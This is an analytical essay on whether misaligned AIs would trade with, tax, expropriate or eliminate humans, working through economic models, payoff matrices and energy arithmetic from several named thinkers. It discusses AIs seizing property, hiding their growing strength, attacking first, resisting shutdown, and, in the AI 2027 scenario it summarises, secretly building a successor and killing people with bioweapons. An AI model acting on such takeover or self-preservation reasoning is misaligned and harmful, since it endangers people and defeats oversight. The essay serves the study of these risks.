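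Ricardo's theorem also requires uneven abilities, since neither side gains from trade if one is better at everything by the same factor. But uneven abilities don't guarantee a living wage. Suppose hardware is plentiful, and an AI needs 0.1 kWh to match a day of human programming and 2 kWh to match a day of human economics. People would then do best as economists, but they would earn at most 2 kWh a day, which is too little to live on. Tabarrok is right about wages only if there is some kind of work in which replacing a person costs more than the person's upkeep, and enough demand for that work to employ nearly everyone.

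Tabarrok accepts that uneven abilities are not enough, because AI might make the things people produce so abundant that their prices collapse, so he relies more on technology and investment. Better machines make people more productive in a way they never did for horses, because a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't. He also argues that people will own the AIs and spend much of the profit on goods and services that other people provide, such as restaurant service. He worries most about robots of roughly human intelligence that are cheap enough to take many jobs but do little to speed up research or make society richer.

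Technology that helps workers may not stop their wages from falling if full automation improves much faster. A comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, by the same writer, gives a simple model in which investors choose between equipment for people and machines that work without them. If labour receives two-thirds of the income from production that still uses people, wages fall unless the technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If automation improves by 10 per cent a year and tools for people by only 1.5 per cent, wages fall by nearly 3 per cent a year and halve in about 25 years. Another commenter suggested that horses may have become less productive once people rebuilt the roads for cars. Human workers could likewise become less productive in companies where nearly all their colleagues were AIs.

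In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as long as somebody enforces people's property rights. Tabarrok makes the same assumption when he expects the owners of AIs to spend their profits on human services. A misaligned AI that had taken over might not respect those rights.

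### Trading with ants

A common argument against expecting superintelligences to trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) agrees that they don't, but disagrees with the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer, or that people could simply take what they have. She argues that ants could do a lot of useful work if people could hire them.

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carry glue into cracks, or look for smoke inside walls. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. The colony could therefore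 clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

People could not get most of these services from ants by force. They can kill ants or take their crumbs, but they can't make a colony clean a pipe. Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them something in return, and ants may lack the memory and stable identity to keep an agreement for even five minutes. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not stop AIs from trading with people.

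This is a convincing account of ants, but being able to talk removes only one obstacle to trade. Ants pass the upkeep test in Grace's example because a colony costs $5 a day and nobody has a cheaper way to do the same work. If an engineer built ant-sized robots that ran on $1 of electricity a day, people would stop hiring ants at $5, however well the ants could talk. Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, and humans will then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. She wonders whether AIs will want to trade with ants for longer than with people.

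Grace replies that even an unskilled creature can be useful by getting out of the way. If people could ask ants to leave the kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both would gain. An AI that wanted to build on a city might find it cheaper to pay the residents to move than to fight them. But people could make this deal only while they had somewhere else to go, and only once for each place they left. In Grace's other version, the ants leave and people don't kill them. That saves the ants' lives, but it is not a trade in Ricardo's sense, because the ants would have been better off if people had left them alone.

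Grace's argument is stronger if AIs become very powerful while they still need people for some work, as Ajeya Cotra thinks they might. In that case, Grace expects humans to keep many niche uses for a while. But niche work would support only the workers and their families. An AI that needed a million technicians would have no economic reason to feed the other eight billion people.

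## When a stronger party buys, taxes or takes

An AI that wants something people own can buy it, take a share of it every year or seize all of it. Bandits and kings have faced the same choice, and economists have studied when each option works best for them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence that gives human welfare zero weight. The AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson works through four cases, each putting the humans in a worse position than the last.

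### Four ways to get zinc

In the most hopeful case, governments can still punish the AI. If it steals zinc, they can fine it, limit its electricity or computing, cut off its internet access or keep a deposit it posted to guarantee good behaviour. The AI would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather pay the market price than be punished for stealing. It therefore buys zinc whenever it expects governments to punish theft, which they will do only if punishment costs them less than tolerating the theft. If punishment costs $1 million, the threat deters a theft of $5 million but not one of $200,000. Thompson accepts this because societies tolerate some crime when perfect policing would cost too much. An AI could exploit this tolerance by repeatedly stealing small amounts, unless governments punished small thefts even when doing so cost more than the theft.

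In the next case, several superintelligences are too strong to punish, and each controls its own territory. If one takes everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. An AI that expects this may take only part of what people produce, leaving them enough that they stay. This helps people whose value lies in their skills. But they can't take a mine or a field with them, and an AI that mainly wanted the land would prefer that they leave. The rival would also need a reason to let them in, and the AIs might collude.

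If a single AI dominates the world, people have nowhere to go. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler secure enough to take from the same people every year has a stake in their prosperity. If the AI seized all the zinc, people would have little reason to make more, so it might do better by taxing them. It might also limit its own taxes, as some rulers have done to encourage investment. Suppose people produce 100 tonnes under a 30 per cent tax, so the AI collects 30. If a promise never to charge more than 25 per cent persuaded them to produce 140, it would collect 35. But people might not believe the promise, because nobody could punish the AI for breaking it.

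In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no stake in what people produce later. If people stockpile zinc to sell, the AI will steal it, so they make only what they need themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth E to the AI and ignoring people is worth I. Because it has to wait for delivery, an AI with a discount factor of β will pay only if β × E is at least I. If E is 50 and I is 40, it pays when β is at least 0.8. People then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson bases this case on a study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

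An AI able to steal zinc could presumably also take back its payment. People would therefore do better to ask for things they could use up at once, such as food and medicine, than for money. The AI might also force people to produce more than they needed. Thompson treats slavery as a form of taxation, and argues that a patient slave-owner would give people food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them.

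The AI pays for zinc only when it fears punishment or when people have not yet produced what it wants. When it skims or taxes, it doesn't need to buy anything. An AI could therefore stop needing money while it still depended heavily on human work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, unrestrained seizure, occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. People who paid taxes forever to an AI they could not remove would have avoided that outcome, but they would still have lost control of the world.

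### When a patient AI would tax

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it would get every year by taxing. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

and seizing is worth

S + δs/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good if T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing. The denominator is how far its income would fall after a seizure.

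Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The threshold discount factor is then 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 300 and seizing at 190, so it taxes. With a factor of 0.5, it values taxing at 60 and seizing at 110, so it seizes.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. But an AI can have other reasons to want resources early. If it could double whatever it invested each year, 100 units now would be worth 200 next year. Even if it didn't mind waiting, it would then discount next year's income by a factor of 0.5, which is well below the threshold. Insecurity has a similar effect. If the AI's discount factor is 0.95 but a rival has a one in five chance of overthrowing it each year, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is also just low enough for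 it to seize.

### If the AI can do the work itself

The taxing condition depends on the AI's income falling after a seizure. Thompson argues that it would fall because people would have less incentive to produce zinc and the seizure might destroy some of their ability to produce it. Citing comparative advantage, he also expects the AI to save its computing power for work such as interstellar engineering. These are good reasons if only humans will work the mines, but a self-sufficient AI could send in its own machines.

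Thompson does not model this possibility, but one change to his formula will cover it. Replace s with r, the yearly income the AI gets by using the seized land and energy itself, after paying its own running costs. It now taxes only if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − r).

With S at 100 and T at 30, the thresholds are:

| Yearly income after a seizure (r) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
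| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None: it always seizes |

If r is 35, the formula gives a minimum discount factor of about 1.08, which is impossible because a discount factor can't exceed 1. The AI gets more by seizing in both the first year (100 instead of 30) and every later year (35 instead of 30), so seizing is better for it however patient it is.

The AI can gain by replacing people with less productive machines. If people make 100 units a year, keep 70 and pay 30 in tax, the AI gains by replacing them with machines that make only 31 after costs. At that tax rate, people would need to be more than three times as productive as the machines to be worth keeping as taxpayers. The AI could lower the tax to let them keep more, but that would make seizing even more attractive.

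The worst outcome therefore doesn't require an impatient AI. If humans could neither punish nor escape it, even a patient AI might seize everything once it could earn more from their land than they paid in tax.

In his conclusion, Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in what humans own. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might harm people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way. But they may have nothing to pay with, because the AI would have no obvious use for what they own. A self-sufficient AI might also want the land people live on.

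### What fighting would cost

So far the AI has seized everything at no cost. Suppose instead that people fight back, and the seizure costs it W in the first year. If r is greater than T, it will still choose to tax if

W ≥ (S − T) + δ(r − T)/(1 − δ).

With r at 35, W must be at least 115 if the discount factor is 0.9, and at least 565 if it is 0.99. In this case a more patient AI is harder to deter, because it puts more weight on the extra 5 units it will collect every year after the war.

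Lasting damage is a better deterrent to a patient AI. If people could wreck the mines so thoroughly that r fell from 35 to 25, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would go back to taxing, even if it lost nothing else by seizing them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a threat of this kind in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An automatic system, modelled on Russia's "Dead Hand" for launching nuclear weapons, would cripple production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. People could manage without those chips more easily than AIs could. The threat would be weaker against an AI that could disable the system first or quickly rebuild the factories.

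Fighting destroys resources, so both sides have a reason to settle. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs in which each side is equally likely to win and 20 per cent of all resources are destroyed. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than that.

The range of acceptable deals shifts as one side grows stronger. If the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning the same war, they would expect 72 per cent of resources from fighting and humans would expect 8 per cent. Both sides could still gain from a deal, but humans could get no more than 28 per cent. If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, humans could get no more than 1 per cent.

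Humans who saw this shift coming might prefer to fight early. At even odds they would expect 40 per cent from war, more than the 8 to 28 per cent they could hope for later. The AIs could promise to honour an equal split forever, but humans could not enforce this once the AIs were stronger. The AIs might hide their growing strength or attack first.

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about avoiding violence than about wages. He argues that even an AI that could easily take over the world would first compare doing so with getting rich lawfully, and that as AIs grow richer they have less to gain by robbing people. Suppose AIs own 99 per cent of everything and a war would destroy 2 per cent. Even if they were certain to win and took all that humans had, they would end up with 98 per cent of the original total, less than they had before. Barnett compares this to a billionaire, who has little reason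 to rob someone on the minimum wage.

The argument depends on how quickly the cost of war falls. If a war would destroy only 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth, the AIs would finish with 99.9 per cent and gain by fighting. Much of the damage in wars between people comes from resistance, and a much stronger side might face little. In Barnett's comparison, AIs also already own nearly everything. If they became strong enough to win with little destruction while people still owned half the world's wealth, they would have far more to gain.

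### Giving AIs property and contracts

AIs can get rich lawfully only if the law lets them own things. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that it should, to keep humans safe. Today an AI belongs to the company that made it. Anyone who makes a deal with it can refuse to pay, and the company can confiscate its earnings or delete it. A company that finds its AI is misaligned will usually want to retrain it or shut it down, and the AI has reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, in which an attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side.

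| | AIs attack | AIs do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Both get 1,000 | Humans get 5,000, AIs get 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans get 0, AIs get 5,000 | Both get 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back. Both sides in this prisoner's dilemma therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given them 3,000 each.

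Threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, since an AI that already expects to lose everything has little to fear from a fine. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be shut down. Such a right would take about as much from humans as it gave to AIs, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would fail too, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it.

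They propose that AIs should instead be able to make contracts, own property (including money) and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either party could sue the other for cheating. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Developers' private deals with AIs would also be more believable if courts could enforce them.

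The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if a party discounts very little between exchanges. With a discount factor of δ from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth at most 3/(1 − δ). At a factor of 0.99 that is 300, so no number of exchanges will bring it to 5,000. Reaching 5,000 would take a factor of at least 0.9994. If the two sides traded every day, that would be about 0.80 a year, which does not require much patience. If they traded once a year, almost any impatience would make attacking more attractive. Salib and Goldstein point out that the numbers are only illustrative, but the gains from trade do have to be frequent or large compared with what an attack would win.

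Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side must trust the other not to attack first. Suppose lasting trade is worth V to the AIs. Trading is their better choice only if they believe the chance that humans will also cooperate is at least

1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, they must be 99.9 per cent sure. If it is 6,000, they need to be only 50 per cent sure, and if it is 14,000, only 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for them. Humans would be giving up a valuable advantage to show that they intended to cooperate.

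They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Studies of war generally find that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to fight. But all the evidence is about people who needed food and had goods or labour that others wanted, so it is weak evidence of how a self-sufficient AI would behave.

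The rights could also backfire, because an AI might use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or computing power until it no longer had to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to report how they used their computing power, and they could not improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone. If the AI owned property, a court would at least be able to take it as a penalty. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private.

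They think the scheme would not restrain an AI strong enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. Trade in resources such as land would last only until those resources had passed to whoever valued them most, and then humans would need to sell their labour. They also share Noah Smith's worry that an AI short of energy would gain by letting people starve.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes a separate economic case for giving AIs property and contract rights. It cites economists' estimates that AI workers could speed up progress as much as a new Industrial Revolution. Such a speedup would give people a strong reason to grant the rights but would not give AIs a reason to respect people's property.

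### Whether AIs would protect human property

AIs might respect human property to protect their own. Barnett expects AIs with different goals to need reliable laws to trade with one another, and he expects those laws to develop out of human ones. If AIs seized the wealth of everyone who could no longer produce much, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be next. Newer models will make today's AIs obsolete, just as age eventually makes people unable to work. Barnett thinks societies that don't seize the savings of people over eighty are partly protecting everyone who expects to grow old.

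A rough calculation shows that this motive for restraint is weaker when humans own more. If AIs owned 99 per cent of all wealth and humans owned 1 per cent, dividing up the human share would make each AI about 1 per cent richer. The seizure would not be worth it if it also raised an AI's chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point. But if humans still owned half of all wealth, seizing it would double what each AI had, which would be worth up to a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. People would therefore be in the greatest danger if they lost the ability to defend their property while they still owned a lot of it.

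Critics reply that AIs could respect one another's property and exclude humans. A rule that only AIs may own land would not threaten any AI, so AIs might take human land under it with almost no added risk to themselves. European settlers enforced one another's land titles while taking land from Native Americans. AIs might also be better than people at making agreements they could not break, which would help them divide what they took without fighting. And if they could foresee that no group of AIs would ever be in the humans' position, they would not have to fear that taking from humans would set a precedent for taking from AIs.

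Barnett doubts that a conflict over property would simply set AIs against humans. Running a very intelligent AI is expensive, so he expects many AIs to be only as intelligent as their jobs require, and some might be no more capable than people. A coalition of the strongest AIs could decide to rob these weaker AIs as well, or workers of every kind could turn against owners. AIs that feared becoming targets might prefer to defend everybody's property. This is plausible if there are many AIs with different goals and none can dominate the rest. It is much less plausible if the strongest AIs can instil their goals in the weaker ones, since a large population might then act as a single agent.

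The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein mention in a discussion of legal protections, offers some support to both sides. It seized everything its victims owned and used the proceeds to find more victims. Many were merchants of Jewish descent, but the seizures harmed trade in general. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Barnett expects a seizure to cause this kind of damage. But the damage did not stop the Inquisition, which kept the seized property while other people bore most of the cost. A few powerful AIs might likewise gain from taking human property even if AIs as a group would lose.

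### People who live on capital

If wages fell below what people need to live on, those who still had enough would mostly live on capital, such as shares, land and pension funds. Someone with $200,000 in shares that return 5 per cent gets $10,000 a year. If AI made companies so productive that the return rose to 20 per cent, they would get $40,000, even if nobody would pay them to work. They would depend on companies continuing to pay them as shareholders.

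An employer has a reason to keep paying wages, because workers can refuse to produce anything until they are paid, as in Thompson's bleakest case. Human shareholders in a factory run by AIs can't protect their dividends this way, because the factory will produce as much after they lose their shares as it did before.

The extended version of Thompson's model shows how exposed human owners would be if AIs did all the work. Suppose a factory run entirely by AIs makes 100 units a year, and its human owners keep 70 and pay 30 in tax to a dominant AI. If the AI seized the factory, it would get all 100 units every year, so r would be 100, far above the T of 30. If seizure cost nothing, the AI would prefer it to taxing at any discount factor. At a factor of 0.9, seizure would have to cost at least 700 units, or seven years' output, to deter it. People whose work the AI still needed would be safer,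 even if they were much poorer than the owners.

The AI could take shareholders' wealth without openly seizing their shares, either by issuing new shares or by raising taxes. If the AIs running a company doubled the number of shares and kept the new ones, everyone else's stake would halve. Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse danger, that governments might tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' property rights meant little. They think this unlikely, because foreign companies and resident foreigners usually keep most of what they earn even though they can't vote, and governments that overtaxed them would lose the benefits of trade. Human shareholders in an AI economy would also have property without political power, but AIs would lose no trade by taxing them.

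Most people own too little capital to live on, so they would need public payments. Those payments would be only as secure as the government's power to collect taxes from AIs or their owners.

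## The argument that humans cost too much to keep

Some argue that an AI would get rid of people because they use resources it wants. This argument has several popular versions, which differ over who stops supporting people and why.

### Atoms, factories and budgets

The best-known version of the argument is a sentence by Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines an AI that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals. Such an AI neither hates nor loves you, he writes, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In a later challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, he described this as an opportunity cost. By leaving you alive, a paperclip maximiser gives up the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan (2016) accepted this step on his blog and objected mainly to the idea that AIs might become powerful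 very quickly.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, illustrates the argument. In the darker of its two endings, misaligned American and Chinese AIs secretly design a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves their goals instead of people's. Its robot factories fill the zones governments have set aside for them, and then large parts of the ocean. By early 2030 the only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 builds around them for about three months, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. It then finds people "too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It bears them no malice, but the American AI whose goals it inherits cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects.

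In other accounts, supporting people becomes an expense that nobody needs to pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people largely because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AIs did the work, a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to listen to its citizens. AI businesses could also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggled to afford necessities even in a very rich economy. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* includes a mild form of this. It compares governments that depend on AI companies for revenue to a poor country with giant oil fields.

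*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that could happen without any AI seizing power or wanting anyone dead, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual accounts, describes this process as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Suppose a family lives on $30,000 a year and spends $8,000 on food. If demand for land from AI businesses raises the price of that food to $40,000, the family goes hungry, though nobody has compared the cost of feeding them with the cost of killing them. Consensus-1, which controls everything, makes that comparison itself. A government could save the family with a payment that might be tiny relative to the economy, but it would need a reason to pay.

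### Four premises

The argument that a rogue AI would remove people because of their cost has four premises:

1. The AI always wants more resources.
2. Humans use resources that it wants.
3. Removing humans costs the AI less than keeping them.
4. Nothing else outweighs the saving.

The first premise fails for an AI whose wants are all capped, and nobody knows whether training would produce such an AI. The fourth depends on whether the AI values people at all or has some other reason to spare them. The second and third are mostly about physical quantities, so they can be tested with arithmetic, but the answer changes enormously depending on what one counts as the cost.

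### Food and sunlight

At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 billion watts, or 0.8 terawatts (TW). Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this figure in his essay on the Sun, and adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily spare the energy. Human bodies use the equivalent of about 5 millionths of the roughly 174,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about 2 quadrillionths of the Sun's total output.

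Yudkowsky's main example uses a much larger amount of energy, all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He imagines a superintelligence that has enclosed the Sun in a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors. He compares asking the AI for the Earth's share, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. On the same scale, the energy that human bodies use would cost Arnault less than a twentieth of a cent.

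It doesn't matter that the comparison mixes an AI's income with Arnault's wealth. If his fortune earned 5 per cent a year, the same share of his income would be $3.86 a year, and he would have to set aside $77 to pay that every year for ever.

Yudkowsky argues that Arnault can easily afford $77 and still won't give it to you. He could spend $77 on countless other things, and he would run out of money after about two billion of them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the solar system's size alone would protect the Earth. But it doesn't show that an AI would refuse to spare the Earth, since Arnault does spend $77 on things he wants.

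Leaving a gap in the shell would also be harder than it sounds, because the Earth moves. A fixed gap would let sunlight reach the Earth for less than two days a year. The AI could leave an empty strip along the Earth's whole orbit, or have its collectors move aside as the Earth went by.

Either way, the gap would have to be much wider than the Earth, because the Sun is so large. If the collectors were as far from the Sun as Mercury is, people on Earth would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres across to see the whole Sun, which is nearly 70 times the Earth's diameter. Most of the light coming through would miss the Earth.

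| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Equivalent for Arnault |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| All the light through a gap that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| All the light through a permanent strip | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

The AI could recover most of this light by putting more collectors beyond the Earth's orbit. The energy it gave up would then be close to Yudkowsky's figure again, but it would have to build the extra collectors and keep all its collectors out of the way for as long as it wanted the Earth to have daylight.

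The AI would also have to deal with the shell's waste heat. Almost all the energy that an AI uses ends up as heat, and the shell would have to radiate that heat into space. If it did so equally in every direction, the Earth would receive as much energy from the shell as it now gets from the Sun. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, that would be about twice what it gets today, which is slightly more than Venus gets. The AI would therefore have to deliberately point its radiators away from the Earth, though this might take very little energy.

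### Land, matter and heat

An AI would have to build up its industry on Earth before it could enclose the Sun, and people use a much larger share of Earth's resources than of the Sun's energy.

Human atoms are worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms weigh 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An AI that wanted carbon or iron would find far more of both in ordinary rock. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms is more persuasive if "atoms" stands for everything people need, as it does when he later discusses opportunity costs.

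Land is a more serious cost. Farms cover about a third of the Earth's land, or roughly 6,000 square metres per person. Suppose the sunlight there averages 200 watts per square metre and solar panels turn a fifth of it into electricity. One person's share of the farmland could then supply

6,000 × 200 × 0.2 = 240,000 watts,

which is 2,400 times what their body uses. For the whole population, the electricity that an AI gives up by leaving farms alone is about 1,900 TW, compared with the 0.8 TW in the bodies the farms feed.

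But an AI that wanted the land and also wanted people alive could feed them without farming. If it turned electricity into food with an efficiency of 5 per cent, it would need 2,000 watts per person, or 16 TW for everyone, which is less than 1 per cent of the power it could get from the land. So an AI that left people their farmland would give up far more power than it needs to feed them.

The Earth's climate could be the most expensive thing to preserve. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight and gives off the same amount of heat. If industry releases extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that too. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

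new temperature = 255 × (1 + extra heat / 120,000)^(1/4),

where 255 kelvin (−18 °C) is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space today and the extra heat is in terawatts. People's machines now release about 18 TW, which makes little difference. At 1,900 TW the planet would warm by about 1 °C, at 12,000 TW by about 6 °C, and at 120,000 TW by about 48 °C. These figures leave out effects such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse.

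Solar panels on the ground would add only a little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The limit on warming would matter to an AI that ran fusion reactors or beamed power down from space. If it could otherwise run 120,000 TW of industry on Earth, it would have to give up more than 98 per cent of that to keep the warming to 1 °C. That is about 150,000 times the power human bodies use.

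The AI could avoid the limit by putting its industry in space, where it would have room for far larger radiators. It would then lose very little in the long run by keeping the Earth cool, mainly the time it took to move.

### The cost of delay

Ryan Greenblatt also thinks delay would probably be the main drawback for an AI. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

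A simple model shows when a delay of this size is plausible. Suppose an AI's industry doubles in size every D months, and that removing people would multiply the land and energy available to it on Earth by m. It would then reach any later size sooner by

time saved = D × log₂(m).

If people occupied half of everything useful on Earth, removing them would double what the AI had and save it one doubling time. If they occupied a tenth, removing them would save about 15 per cent of a doubling time. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy of late 2028 would take about a year to double without human trade, so removing people would save the AI between eight weeks and a year in those two cases. The saving would fall below a month only if industry doubled much faster or people took up very little of what the AI wanted. *AI 2027* allows that robot economies might eventually double in a few weeks or less.

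Even a year matters very little to an AI that cares only about how much it gets in the end. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything that leaves today to reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the limit as about 16.6 billion light-years for something that travels at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord calls everything within it the affectable universe. An AI that set out a year late would lose one light-year from the edge. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the share it lost would be about

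3 × 1 / 16.6 billion = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or roughly a fifth of a billionth. A month's delay would cost about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. An AI that travelled at half the speed of light would lose the same share, because its range and its yearly loss would both halve.

An AI that never left the solar system would lose about the same share. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a one-year delay would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining light. Greenblatt's upper limit of a billionth therefore seems to hold even if the delay lasted a year instead of a month.

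All this assumes that the AI values a galaxy equally whether it gets it now or later. If it instead valued things 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay to everything it wanted would lose it about 0.4 per cent of the value. That is nearly 300 million times the share of the universe it would lose. An AI that wanted the largest possible industry in 2035, and whose industry doubled every year, would have 5.6 per cent less industry in 2035 if it started a month late.

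Greenblatt recognises this exception, saying that a very small wish to keep people alive might not be enough if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of what it valued. An AI could be far more patient than any person and still lose more than a millionth, since this happens at any yearly discount factor below about 0.99999. However, he adds that impatient AIs would also be easier to make deals with.

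If several AIs were expanding as fast as they could, one that paused for a month to protect people might also permanently lose ground to the others. They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but Greenblatt acknowledges that they might fail to agree.

### When people would cost the most

The share of an AI's energy that human bodies represent falls as the AI grows.

| Energy the AI controls | Human bodies' 0.8 TW as a share |
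|---|---|
| 1 TW | 80% |
| 10 TW | 8% |
| 1,000 TW | 0.08% |
| 174,000 TW (all the sunlight reaching the Earth) | 0.0005% |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10⁻¹³% |

An AI whose power supply doubled every year would go from 1 TW to 1,000 TW in ten years, and would reach the whole output of the Sun in just under fifty. This suggests that people would be in the greatest danger at the start, when keeping them alive would take most of the AI's power.

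But an AI with 1 TW of power can't run on food, and it can't use farmland until it has made enough solar panels to cover it. Until then, it would lose little by letting people farm the land. It would gain more by taking over power stations and factories, and it might still need people to run them.

The AI would give up the most energy by leaving people their land after it had filled the rest of the Earth but before it could easily expand into space. If it had 2,000 TW at that point, for example, the 1,900 TW it could get from farmland would nearly double its supply. Once it had the whole output of the Sun, the same land would increase its supply by only about one part in 200 billion.

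Consensus-1 kills people at this point, when its factories have run out of room. Five years later it has put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. A trillion tons is about 3 billionths of Mercury, and *AI 2027* notes that an AI that wanted to preserve the Earth could use material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. So in the story, killing people mostly gets the AI its resources sooner, which would still be worth doing for an AI that placed no value on people.

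A commenter on Caplan's post thought an indifferent AI might just as well ignore people and move into space, where conditions suit it better. The commenter cited the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another. Schmidhuber compares people to ants, which humans have not wiped out even though all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the people. This is a reasonable prediction about an AI already in space, but an AI would have to build its first rockets and factories on Earth, where it might show people as little concern as people show the ants on a building site.

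### Whether removing people would be cheaper

The third premise compares the cost of removing people once with the cost of keeping them for as long as the AI exists. Suppose that removing them costs K, keeping them costs u a year, and the AI has a discount factor of δ. Removing them is cheaper if

K < u/(1 − δ).

With a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is 20 times the energy the AI gives up each year to keep humans. If the AI counts only the 0.8 TW that human bodies use, it would spend up to 16 terawatt-years to get rid of people. If it counts the 16 TW needed to grow their food indoors, it would spend up to 320, and if it counts the electricity it could get from their farmland, about 38,000. The world's machines now use about 18 terawatt-years a year, so a difficult war might not be worth it on the first measure, but almost any war would be on the last.

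This formula doesn't include the AI's total wealth. The premise can be true even if people's upkeep is only two quadrillionths of that wealth, because removing them might cost even less.

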